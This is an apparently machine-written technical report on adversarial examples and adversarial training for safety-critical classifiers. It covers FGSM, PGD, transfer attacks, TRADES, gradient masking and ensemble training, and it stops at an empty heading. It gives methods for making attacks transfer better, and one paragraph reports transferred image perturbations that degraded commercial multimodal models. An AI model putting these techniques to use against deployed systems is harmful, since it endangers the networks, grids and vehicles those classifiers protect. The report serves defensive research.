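# Adversarial training on white-box and transferred examples for safety-critical classifiers

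## Classifiers, attackers and why attacks transfer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It may label a network connection "normal" or "hostile", or a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "yield". Most modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled data, and an attacker can often change the label by altering an input slightly in a well-chosen direction, even though a person would see no difference. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists demonstrations against linear spam filters from 2004 and against deep neural networks from about a decade later.

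Adversarial training teaches a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. NIST considers it one of the most promising defences. The defender can compute the examples on the classifier itself or on other models for the same task, because an example that fools one model often fools another. Mixed training uses both kinds, usually with unaltered data as well. How much mixed training helps depends on what the attacker knows and why attacks transfer between models.

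### What a wrong label costs

A classifier is safety-critical if its wrong labels can injure people, damage equipment or cut off a service people rely on. It can miss something dangerous (a false negative) or raise an alarm over something harmless (a false positive), and the harm from each kind of error depends on how the classifier is used.

An intrusion detector reads summaries of network traffic, such as packet sizes and connection times, and flags connections that look like attacks. A missed attack leaves an intruder inside the network, perhaps within reach of machines that control physical equipment. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, or blocks a legitimate user if the detector acts by itself. One false alarm does little harm, but a detector that inspects a million harmless connections a day and flags one in a thousand produces a thousand false alarms, too many for analysts to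 read them all.

A grid-fault classifier uses voltage and current measurements from a power line to detect short circuits, and often to identify their type and location. If it misses one, current keeps flowing into the fault, which can destroy a transformer, start a fire or spread the disturbance to neighbouring lines. A false alarm may cause protective equipment to disconnect a healthy line, and the remaining lines then have to carry its load.

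A traffic-sign reader labels camera images for a driver-assistance system or a self-driving car. If it reads a stop sign as a speed limit, the car may enter a junction without slowing. If it reports a stop sign where there is none, the car may brake hard with traffic behind it.

An intruder wants to evade detection, but a saboteur who wants a blackout may do just as well by causing false alarms. NIST notes that anomaly detection needs very low rates of both missed detections and false alarms, and that trying to achieve both at once leaves models open to adversarial attack. A single accuracy figure for a defended classifier therefore does not show which of the two errors the defence prevents.

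### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker can alter the input. Usually ε caps the change to each pixel or feature separately (the maximum norm, ℓ∞). On an image with 256 brightness levels, ε = 16/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 16 levels. Other budgets cap the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs (ℓ2) or the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). The ℓ1 budget suits an attacker who changes a few features a lot. Each feature must also stay within its legal range, and the attacker may be unable to change some features.

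The budget ε is a proxy for whether the altered input would still pass for the original or still do its job. A small ε works fairly well as a proxy for photographs, but less well where features depend on each other, as they do in network traffic. A feature-space attack edits the numbers given to the classifier, whether or not a real packet, signal or object could produce them. NIST cites two studies of network-security classifiers in which methods borrowed from image attacks produced examples that could not exist. A small per-pixel budget can also exclude realistic changes. Stickers on a road sign far exceed it, yet drivers can still read the sign.

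Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated set of attacks. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that fool the classifier. This rate means little unless its denominator is stated, because a rate calculated over all inputs can include those that the classifier would have got wrong without the attack.

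Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss L, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. To find an adversarial example, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The attacker chooses the direction of this change using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as one feature increases.

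Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. The sign function replaces each nonzero entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε. The attack requires one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, one kind of neural network had an error rate of 89.4% on handwritten digits altered by this attack.

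Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is a step size smaller than ε and Π pulls any feature that has strayed too far back to within ε of its original value. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point, so the path can bend with the loss. Mądry and colleagues started their runs from random points within the budget. For five images from each of two datasets they made 100,000 such starts and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

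An attack fools the model it is computed on much more often when it takes several small steps instead of one large one. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked the image classifier ResNet-50 on 1,000 images with ε = 16/255. One FGSM step fooled it on 49.2% of the images, while ten steps of 1.6/255 each fooled it on 99.6%.

### What the attacker knows

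Both formulas need the gradient of a model, and an attacker may not have the target model, meaning the one that he wants to fool. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe an attacker's knowledge by four components: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the learned weights. Whether the attacker can observe the target's outputs is a further matter. Roughly in order of decreasing knowledge, the cases look like this:

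| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Everything: weights, architecture, training data, any defence | White-box attack: compute gradients on the target model itself |
| Architecture and training data, but not the weights | Train a near-copy and transfer attacks from it |
| The target's outputs, as scores or as bare labels | Query attack: try an input, observe the output, improve the input |
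| Only the task, and some data of the same kind | Transfer attack from an independently trained model |

A surrogate model is another model for the same task, and a transfer attack uses adversarial examples built on the surrogate against the target. NIST calls the top row white-box and the bottom row black-box. It also counts query access as black-box, and calls the cases in between gray-box. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them because they give the worst case. This includes the adaptive attack, which an attacker designs against the finished defence knowing how it works.

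The rows are only roughly ordered, because an attacker may see the target's outputs without knowing what data it was trained on, or may have the same public dataset without seeing any outputs. Attackers can also combine methods, for example by labeling their own data with the target's outputs and training a surrogate on the result.

Query attacks have become efficient. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, even some that see only the final label. That is a small number to send to a web service, but an intrusion detector may log an alarm for each failed attempt. A transfer attack needs no trial attempts on the target, which makes it attractive where they might be observed. Researchers evaded the email filter of the security firm Proofpoint by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real system. NIST lists this case as a demonstration,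 not an attack in the wild. Actual criminals often use simpler methods. A study of a commercial phishing detector, also cited by NIST, found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the detector was uncertain about. Their makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation.

Defenders use surrogates too. They can train a classifier on static examples, which they compute once on fixed models and do not update as the classifier changes. For testing they need a held-out surrogate, one not used in training, because otherwise the test only repeats attacks from training.

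### A transfer attack on three features

For example, an intrusion detector might score each connection with a weighted sum of three features, using weights w = (2, −1, 1), and flag any connection that scores above zero. A hostile connection has a score of 0.9, so the detector flags it. The attacker can change each feature by at most ε = 0.3.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers the first feature, raises the second and lowers the third, each by 0.3. These changes reduce the score by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, a total of 1.2, so it drops to −0.3 and the classifier labels the connection normal. For any weighted sum, no attack that changes each feature by at most ε can reduce the score more than this sign attack, which reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.3 × 4.

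Now suppose that the attacker has only a surrogate, whose gradient signs are (1, 1, 1), so he lowers all three features. Lowering the first and third reduces the target's score by 0.6 and 0.3, but the second has a negative weight in the target, so lowering it adds 0.3 back. The score falls by only 0.6, to 0.3, and the detector still flags the connection. With ε = 0.5, the second feature still moves the wrong way, but the score falls by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, to −0.1, and the attack succeeds.

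So one wrong sign out of three doubled the budget that the attacker needed, from just over 0.225 to just over 0.45. The effect depends on which sign is wrong. Signs of (−1, −1, 1) also contain only one error, but it falls on the heaviest weight, and the perturbation leaves the score unchanged at any budget. Of the eight possible sign patterns, one flips the label at ε = 0.3 and three do at ε = 0.5. A transfer attack that fails at a small budget may well work at a larger one, so a claim that a classifier resists transfer is incomplete without the value of ε.

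With three features the attacker has to make visible changes, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that small changes add up when there are many features. If a model has n features and an average absolute weight of m, the sign attack moves its score by ε·m·n, which grows with n while the change to each feature stays at ε. In their test, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models, and that this also explains why attacks transfer.

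That broader claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks' linear regions, the zones of input space within which a network's output is an exact weighted sum. The paper argues that if the linear account were right, an image and its FGSM version should fall in the same region. They fell in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction did. The three-feature sum is still a good guide to the direction of an attack, but not to how much the attack will change a deep network's output.

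### Gradient alignment

Over a small enough change, the loss of a smooth classifier behaves almost like a weighted sum with the gradient in place of the weights. Demontis and colleagues use this approximation to compare a transfer attack with a white-box attack. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ for the gradient of the surrogate's. Under an ℓ2 budget, the two attacks raise the target's loss by approximately

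transfer: ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖₂

white-box: ε · ‖g‖₂

Dividing one by the other gives (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖₂ ‖g‖₂), the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is called gradient alignment. At an alignment of 1, the transferred example is as effective as a white-box one. At 0 it has no effect, and below 0 it pushes the target towards the correct label. If the surrogate in the intrusion example has the gradient (1, 1, 1), its alignment with (2, −1, 1) is about 0.47. The sign attack gave a slightly different ratio, 0.5, because it limits the change to each feature rather than the L2 norm of the whole change.

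Alignment is one of three factors in their account. The second is the size of the target's own gradient. A target whose loss barely changes with the input is hard to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The third is how much the surrogate's loss varies when it is retrained on fresh data of the same kind. If the peaks of the loss move with each new training set, an example that sits on one of them is unlikely to fool the target, because the peak depends on the data used to train that particular surrogate.

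They tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, using 5,900 images to train each target, another 5,900 to train each surrogate and no queries. They trained two versions of each learning algorithm, one with stronger regularisation, which penalises complexity during training and so produces a smoother function. The smoother targets had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. On average, the smoother surrogates produced examples that transferred better, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Alignment correlated with the ratio of transferred to white-box error, as the formula predicts.

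A second experiment, on Android malware, is closer to a security application. To keep the malware working, the attacker could only add features to an app, up to 30 of 5,000. The experiment measured the share of malware that passed as legitimate with the detector set to a 0.5% false alarm rate. The main findings held, except that random forests (large sets of decision trees) were much more robust than they had been on digits. They were easy to fool on digits, where the attack changed nearly every pixel and some trees split on a brightness of 0.002. The malware attack changed few features and seldom affected all the trees, so how an attacker's changes are spread across features can matter as much as their total size.

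These networks were small by later standards, with two hidden layers of 50 or 200 neurons. The comparisons of smooth and rough models also hold only within one learning algorithm. Still, NIST's 2025 account of transfer repeats two of the paper's conclusions, about the vulnerability of the target and the complexity of the surrogate. Research on far larger image models has since reached a related idea in a different way. One practical consequence is that a smooth surrogate can give better examples than the target's own gradients if those gradients mislead the attack, which is known as gradient masking.

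### How attackers make examples transfer better

The most thorough white-box attack transfers poorly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which iterative attacks caused more errors than single-step attacks on the model they were computed on, but transferred at lower rates. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2026 benchmark, which computed every attack on ResNet-50 and tested it on that model and twelve others, seven ordinary image classifiers and five with defences. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each model mislabelled. The last column, calculated for this report from their per-model results, excludes the surrogate (ResNet-50), which their own averages include.

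| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average of the 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| FGSM repeated ten times | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| Repeated, with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 33.1 |
| GRA, which averages gradients from nearby points | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 65.4 |

Each extra step fits the example more closely to the surrogate, including to quirks that no other model has. This resembles overfitting in ordinary training. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explicitly compares the surrogate to training data and the unknown target to test data. The remedies all aim for a direction that would still work on a different model.

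With momentum, the attacker follows a running sum of normalized gradients instead of each new gradient. The update is gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₁, where μ sets how much of the past sum to keep. Gradient components that reverse direction from one step to the next cancel out, while those that persist add up. In the table, adding momentum alone raises the attack's success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%.

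With input variation, the attacker resizes, pads or otherwise transforms the image at random before computing the gradient, so the perturbation cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) treats the transformed copies as an implicit ensemble, as if each copy were a slightly different model. Some newer methods search for the best transformation for each image, according to the survey of earlier work in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026).

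A true ensemble uses several surrogates at once, and the intrusion detector example shows why this can help. Suppose one surrogate has the gradient (1, 1, 2) and another has (1, −2, −1). Each has one wrong sign, so an attack using either alone lowers the target's score by only 0.6 at ε = 0.3 and fails. Their average is (1, −0.5, 0.5), whose signs are all correct, so the attack lowers the score by the full 1.2. These numbers were chosen so that averaging corrects both errors. If both surrogates had the same wrong sign, averaging would keep it, so an ensemble of near-identical models helps the attacker little.

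Wang and colleagues list three more families of attack: those that target a network's internal features instead of its final loss, those that modify how the surrogate computes its gradients, and those that train a generator to produce perturbations directly. They also warn that some published methods do not beat older baselines when tested under the same conditions.

A related idea, from work on larger models, is that adversarial examples transfer better when the loss around them is flat. If the loss stays high all around an example, a somewhat different model will probably give it a high loss too, whereas an example on a narrow peak may fail as soon as the peak shifts. At each step, Niu and colleagues sample points around the current example, using the previous gradient to guide where they sample. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ε = 16/255, their attack fooled the eight other models they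 tested on 79.9% of images on average, against 63.7% for unguided sampling. A variant guided by accumulated momentum did marginally better than unguided sampling on the surrogate but worse on the other models, at 58.8%, which is good evidence that an attack can be stronger against the surrogate and still transfer less well.

They also computed adversarial examples on three surrogates together and tested them on five commercial models of the GPT-4o generation from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Average classification success fell from 79.2% on clean images to 74.7% with plain momentum and 47.5% with guided sampling. All the attacks used the same three surrogates, so the difference between their results measures the effect of the sampling but doesn't measure what the ensemble added.

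Attacks succeed much less often when the attacker wants one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) rather than any wrong label. When examples were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, another image network, plain momentum fooled the target on 54.9% of images but produced the chosen label on only 0.2%. Guided sampling raised these rates to 95.9% and 28.6%, but reached only 60.2% and 3.4% against ViT-B, a network of quite different design. An attacker with only a surrogate is therefore much more likely to stop a car's sign reader from recognising a stop sign than to make it report a particular speed limit.

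## Training on the model's own adversarial examples

A defender has access to the classifier's weights, which most attackers lack. In white-box adversarial training, the defender uses these weights to generate adversarial examples throughout training and trains the classifier to classify them correctly. Because the weights keep changing, the defender has to keep generating new examples, which accounts for most of the computation.

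### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss that ordinary training minimises with the highest loss that an attacker could cause on each input within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input and E is the average over labelled examples (x, y). The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no input has a perturbation within the budget that raises the loss much, however the attacker searches for one. But this holds only for the true maximum. A real attack approximates that maximum, and one-step training fails when the approximation is poor.

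With PGD as the attack, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs with their correct labels.
2. Move each input to a random point within its budget.
3. Run several PGD steps on the current network, keeping its weights fixed.
4. Compute the loss at the points where PGD ends, using the original labels.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, discard the adversarial examples and take the next batch.

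Step 5 treats the adversarial examples as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which inputs produce the highest loss. Danskin's theorem justifies treating them as fixed if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

Suppose the three-feature intrusion detector, with weights (2, −1, 1), gives a hostile connection with features (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) a score of 0.9. At ε = 0.3, the white-box attack changes the features to (0.2, 0.7, 0) and lowers the score to −0.3. This raises a standard loss, ln(1 + e^−score), from 0.34 to 0.85. One gradient step on the attacked connection, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to about (2.11, −0.60, 1) and raises its score to just above zero. Because no weight has changed sign, the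 attacked connection is still the lowest-scoring input within the budget, so the detector now flags every version of this connection that the attacker can reach.

An ordinary step on the unaltered connection would have given weights of about (2.14, −0.88, 1.09), and the attack would still have succeeded, with a score of −0.19. The sum of the absolute weights determines how far the attacker can move the score. The adversarial step reduced this sum from 4 to 3.71, while the ordinary step would have raised it to 4.12. A real batch would also contain harmless connections, which push the weights in the opposite direction.

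Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. With seven steps, an update takes eight such pairs instead of one. Ten steps are now common, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for a ten-step training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one. Counting pairs of passes would give eleven times, and the difference may arise because the attack steps do not need gradients for the weights.

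Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design without adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They also found that robust training needs a larger network than ordinary training. On handwritten digits, the smallest networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training made them accurate. A digit classifier trained at ε = 0.3 lost accuracy sharply once the test budget went slightly above that value, so a defender who underestimates the attacker's budget may get little protection.

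### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

A fall in clean accuracy from 95% to 87% would be unacceptable in many safety-critical systems, such as an intrusion detector that has to keep false alarms rare. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a method that lets the defender choose how much clean accuracy to give up.

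They start by splitting the robust error into two parts. A classifier may mislabel an input even without an attack (natural error), or it may label the input correctly but change its answer somewhere within ε (boundary error). The robust error is the sum of the two. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the network's vector of output probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second is large if some x′ within the budget gets a very different output from x, whether or not either output is correct. Raising 1/λ gives this second term more weight, which pushes the boundary between categories away from the data.

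The inner attack in TRADES therefore differs slightly from the one in PGD training. It does not use the label, and searches for the point where the model's output differs most from its output on the clean input. The two outputs are identical at x, which makes the gradient zero there, so Zhang and colleagues start the attack from x plus a little random noise. The second term needs no label, so a defender can also compute it on unlabelled data, which is useful when recordings are plentiful but expert labels are scarce.

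They measured the effect of the weight on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, testing with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the same range of weights reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

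It is less clear whether a classifier must lose clean accuracy to gain robustness. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which it must, by dividing a line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has an error of 50% on both measures. No training method can avoid the trade-off in this example, because the classes lie too close together. Photographs of cats and trucks are not interleaved like this, and the trade-off measured on them may partly reflect a shortage of data or network capacity.

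On a larger network with 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with a common suite of attacks called AutoAttack, later reported lower accuracies of 53.1% and 44.0%, respectively. TRADES still led by about nine points under the stronger test, but each original evaluation had missed adversarial examples for about 3% of the images. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines such overestimates in TRADES.

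### How one-step training can fail

The inner attack accounts for most of the computation in PGD training. Using a single attack step reduces each update from eight pairs of passes to two. This saving matters greatly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used 50 machines to train the network Inception v3 on it. They replaced half of each batch with adversarial examples and gave each of these 0.3 times the weight of a clean example. Their attack, a variant of FGSM, takes one step towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They also drew a new ε for each image, because a network trained at a single ε became robust only at that value.

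At ε = 16, on pixels with values from 0 to 255, adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. Under the repeated version of the same attack, accuracy was only 1.5%, barely above the 0.7% of an undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure but thought it mattered less against attackers without access to the model's weights, because iterative attacks transferred poorly.

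Tramèr and colleagues examined the same network and found a deeper problem. A one-step attack gives a good approximation to the inner maximum only where the loss is close to linear. Training can therefore make the loss on one-step examples small in two ways:

robust model: L(one-step example) ≈ max L ≈ 0

degenerate model: L(one-step example) ≪ max L

In the robust model, no perturbation within the budget does much damage. In the degenerate model, damaging perturbations still exist, but the loss curves so sharply around each input that a single gradient no longer points towards them. This weakens the attack and is a form of gradient masking. The training loss is low for both models, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

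The table gives error rates on 10,000 random test images, including those that a network mislabels without any attack. Both networks have a clean error of 22.0%, and every attack uses ε = 16/256.

| Attack | Undefended Inception v3, error (%) | One-step-trained Inception v3, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step, white-box | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Two steps, white-box | 86.3 | 58.3 |
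| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

The one-step white-box attack raises the trained network's error by less than five points. The same attack computed on other networks raises it more, to between 35.2% and 36.3% depending on the source network. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so a transfer attack that beats the white-box attack suggests that the white-box gradients are misleading. As expected, the white-box attack was stronger against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 50.0% under seven steps of white-box PGD and 64.2% on examples from an independently trained copy.

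In the last row of the table, the attacker first moves every pixel up or down by 8/256 at random, then uses the other half of the budget for a gradient step. This attack computes only one gradient but raises the error to 64.8%, more than two full gradient steps do. The gradient at the original image was therefore a worse direction for the first step than a random one. On the undefended network, two gradient steps did better, as expected.

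Several other measurements support this explanation. Tramèr and colleagues found that the one-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on the undefended network, but only 7% on the trained one. The directions chosen by the two attacks also became less similar, with the average cosine falling from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained network's gradients were larger than the undefended network's, which is evidence against real robustness from a loss that is flat around the data. Examples computed on the trained network were also weaker against other models, giving Inception v4 an error of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples from the undefended Inception v3. If the network had learned to resist a strong attack, its own adversarial examples should have stayed harmful to models without that training.

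One remedy is to use more attack steps during training, which requires the extra computation already described. Another is to compute some of the examples on other, fixed models, whose gradients the classifier's training cannot distort, as Tramèr and colleagues did in ensemble adversarial training.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had already found another way one-step training can give misleading scores. They trained a network on ordinary FGSM examples and tested it with FGSM. It correctly labelled 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images attacked at ε = 8, as if the attack had made the images easier to recognise.

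FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step is simple enough that the network can learn to recognise the resulting pattern and infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label, but misclassifies one made from the same image without it. They checked an older digit classifier by Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leak corrected.

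The remedy for label leaking is to attack without using the true label. For testing, they recommend using the label that the network itself predicts. This works less well in training, where it gave 40.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8, close to the 37.9% without adversarial training. Training on steps towards a random label or the least likely one gave about 76%. When both training and testing used the least likely label, accuracy on attacked images stayed below clean accuracy, as it should without label leaking. Iterative attacks do not leak labels noticeably either, probably because their perturbations are more varied.

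Removing the label leak does not prevent gradient masking. The network in the table above was never trained on an example computed from the true label, but it still reached the degenerate solution.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Research on faster training methods around 2020 showed that one-step training can work for a time and then fail abruptly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD quickly drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises. It resembles the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described, except that the network is already fairly robust before it happens.

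Mądry and colleagues noted that when the perturbation budget ε is small, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against. At large ε, their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD.

A popular remedy is to start the single step from a random point, so that distorting the loss right next to the data is not enough to block the attack. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on handwritten digits and got more than 90% accuracy under the attack used in training but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. Random starts have worked much better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Fast is better than free* (2020) combined a random start with a carefully chosen step size, and RobustBench lists its small ResNet-18 network at 43.2% robust accuracy, within a percentage point of the figure for the much larger PGD-trained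 network of Mądry and colleagues.

A defender can also measure accuracy under PGD on a few held-back examples during training and stop, or return to earlier weights, when it collapses. This takes little computation, but training may end before the network has become as robust as it could be. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead addresses the curvature itself, by adding a penalty that keeps the gradients at different points within the budget pointing in similar directions. In the early-2022 model list on Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, its network has 43.9% robust accuracy and 79.8% clean accuracy, which makes it slightly more robust than the network from *Fast is better than free* but 3.5 points less accurate on clean images. The penalty also adds computation to each update, which offsets part of the saving.

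### White-box robust accuracy and what it costs

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an ordinary network in RobustBench's tests labels 94.8% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. By late 2020, the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard was 65.9% with additional training data and 57.1% without it. Computer-generated images can also provide this benefit. In the early 2022 list, a network trained with them reached 66.1%, half a point behind the leader.

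Bartoldson and colleagues took this much further in 2024 and set a record robust accuracy of 73.7%, about three points above the previous best, with 93.7% clean accuracy. Their network still mislabels about a quarter of attacked images. Clean and robust accuracy have both risen well above their 2017 levels, which suggests that much of the early trade-off between them came from too little data and computation.

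The training run used TRADES with ten attack steps and 500 million samples, with seven synthetic images for every real one. The synthetic set contained 300 million different images. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama took about 4 × 10²², so training a robust classifier for ten categories of very small pictures took at least a fortieth as much computation as training a large language model. A utility with a few thousand recorded line faults would need a good generator of realistic faults to use the same method.

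RobustBench also covers ImageNet, but its example evaluation there uses a budget of only 4/255. Robust accuracy measured this way is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures or with the Inception v3 tests at 16/256.

To find out how much more could come from scale, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted the loss with a formula of the form

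loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other symbols are constants, with B and E depending on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. With good synthetic data, N and D should grow at roughly the same rate. The previous record holder had used too large a network for its budget, and a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images for the same computation, beat it by about a point.

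The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited training images, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. This estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one dataset, so the exact figure is unreliable. It suggests that scaling up the 2024 method would take far too much computation, but it is weaker evidence that no other method could work. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved.

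The remaining 10% may be partly due to attacks that also mislead people. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the record network had misclassified, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.5% over the whole test set. That is close to the predicted plateau, but the assumption is generous and three team members are a very small sample.

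With the language model GPT-4 as a fourth judge, they classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that the images no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of these, most of the human judges made the same wrong choice as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid images. If an attack makes a picture of a cat look convincingly like a dog, training the network to answer "cat" teaches it the wrong label.

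## Adding examples transferred from other models

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training in 2017. It guards against gradient masking by taking some of the adversarial examples from other, fixed models. The network being trained can lower its loss on these examples only by labelling them better.

### The algorithm

The defender first trains a few ordinary classifiers for the same task and freezes their weights. Training the new classifier then repeats four steps:

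1. Take a batch of clean inputs with their correct labels.
2. Pick a source at random from the frozen models and the classifier in training.
3. Compute one-step adversarial examples on that source for half of the inputs, and put them in place of the originals.
4. Update the classifier's weights on the whole batch, using the original labels.

With two frozen models, the adversarial examples come from the classifier itself in about one batch out of three. Half of each batch is adversarial, so about a sixth of all training inputs are white-box examples, a third are transferred examples and half are clean.

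Because the frozen models never change, the defender can compute their gradients once and store them, so the average batch takes less computation than in ordinary one-step training. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the models in memory, which forced them to use smaller batches. Their networks also learned more slowly. Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the training data, compared with 187 for the earlier one-step-trained version.

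Training on a transferred example can leave a classifier open to a white-box attack, as the three-feature intrusion detector shows. Its weights are (2, −1, 1), and the hostile connection has features (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). At ε = 0.3, a surrogate with gradient signs (1, 1, 1) turns the connection into (0.2, 0.1, 0). That point stays the same however the detector's weights change, so the detector can reduce its loss there only by raising the point's score. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to about (2.09, −0.96, 1). The white-box attack still succeeds, with a score of −0.25 instead of −0.30, whereas one step on the white-box example raised that score above zero. The detector was already fairly strong in the direction of the surrogate's example. This is a reason to include the classifier being trained among the sources of adversarial examples.

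### The bound on future attacks

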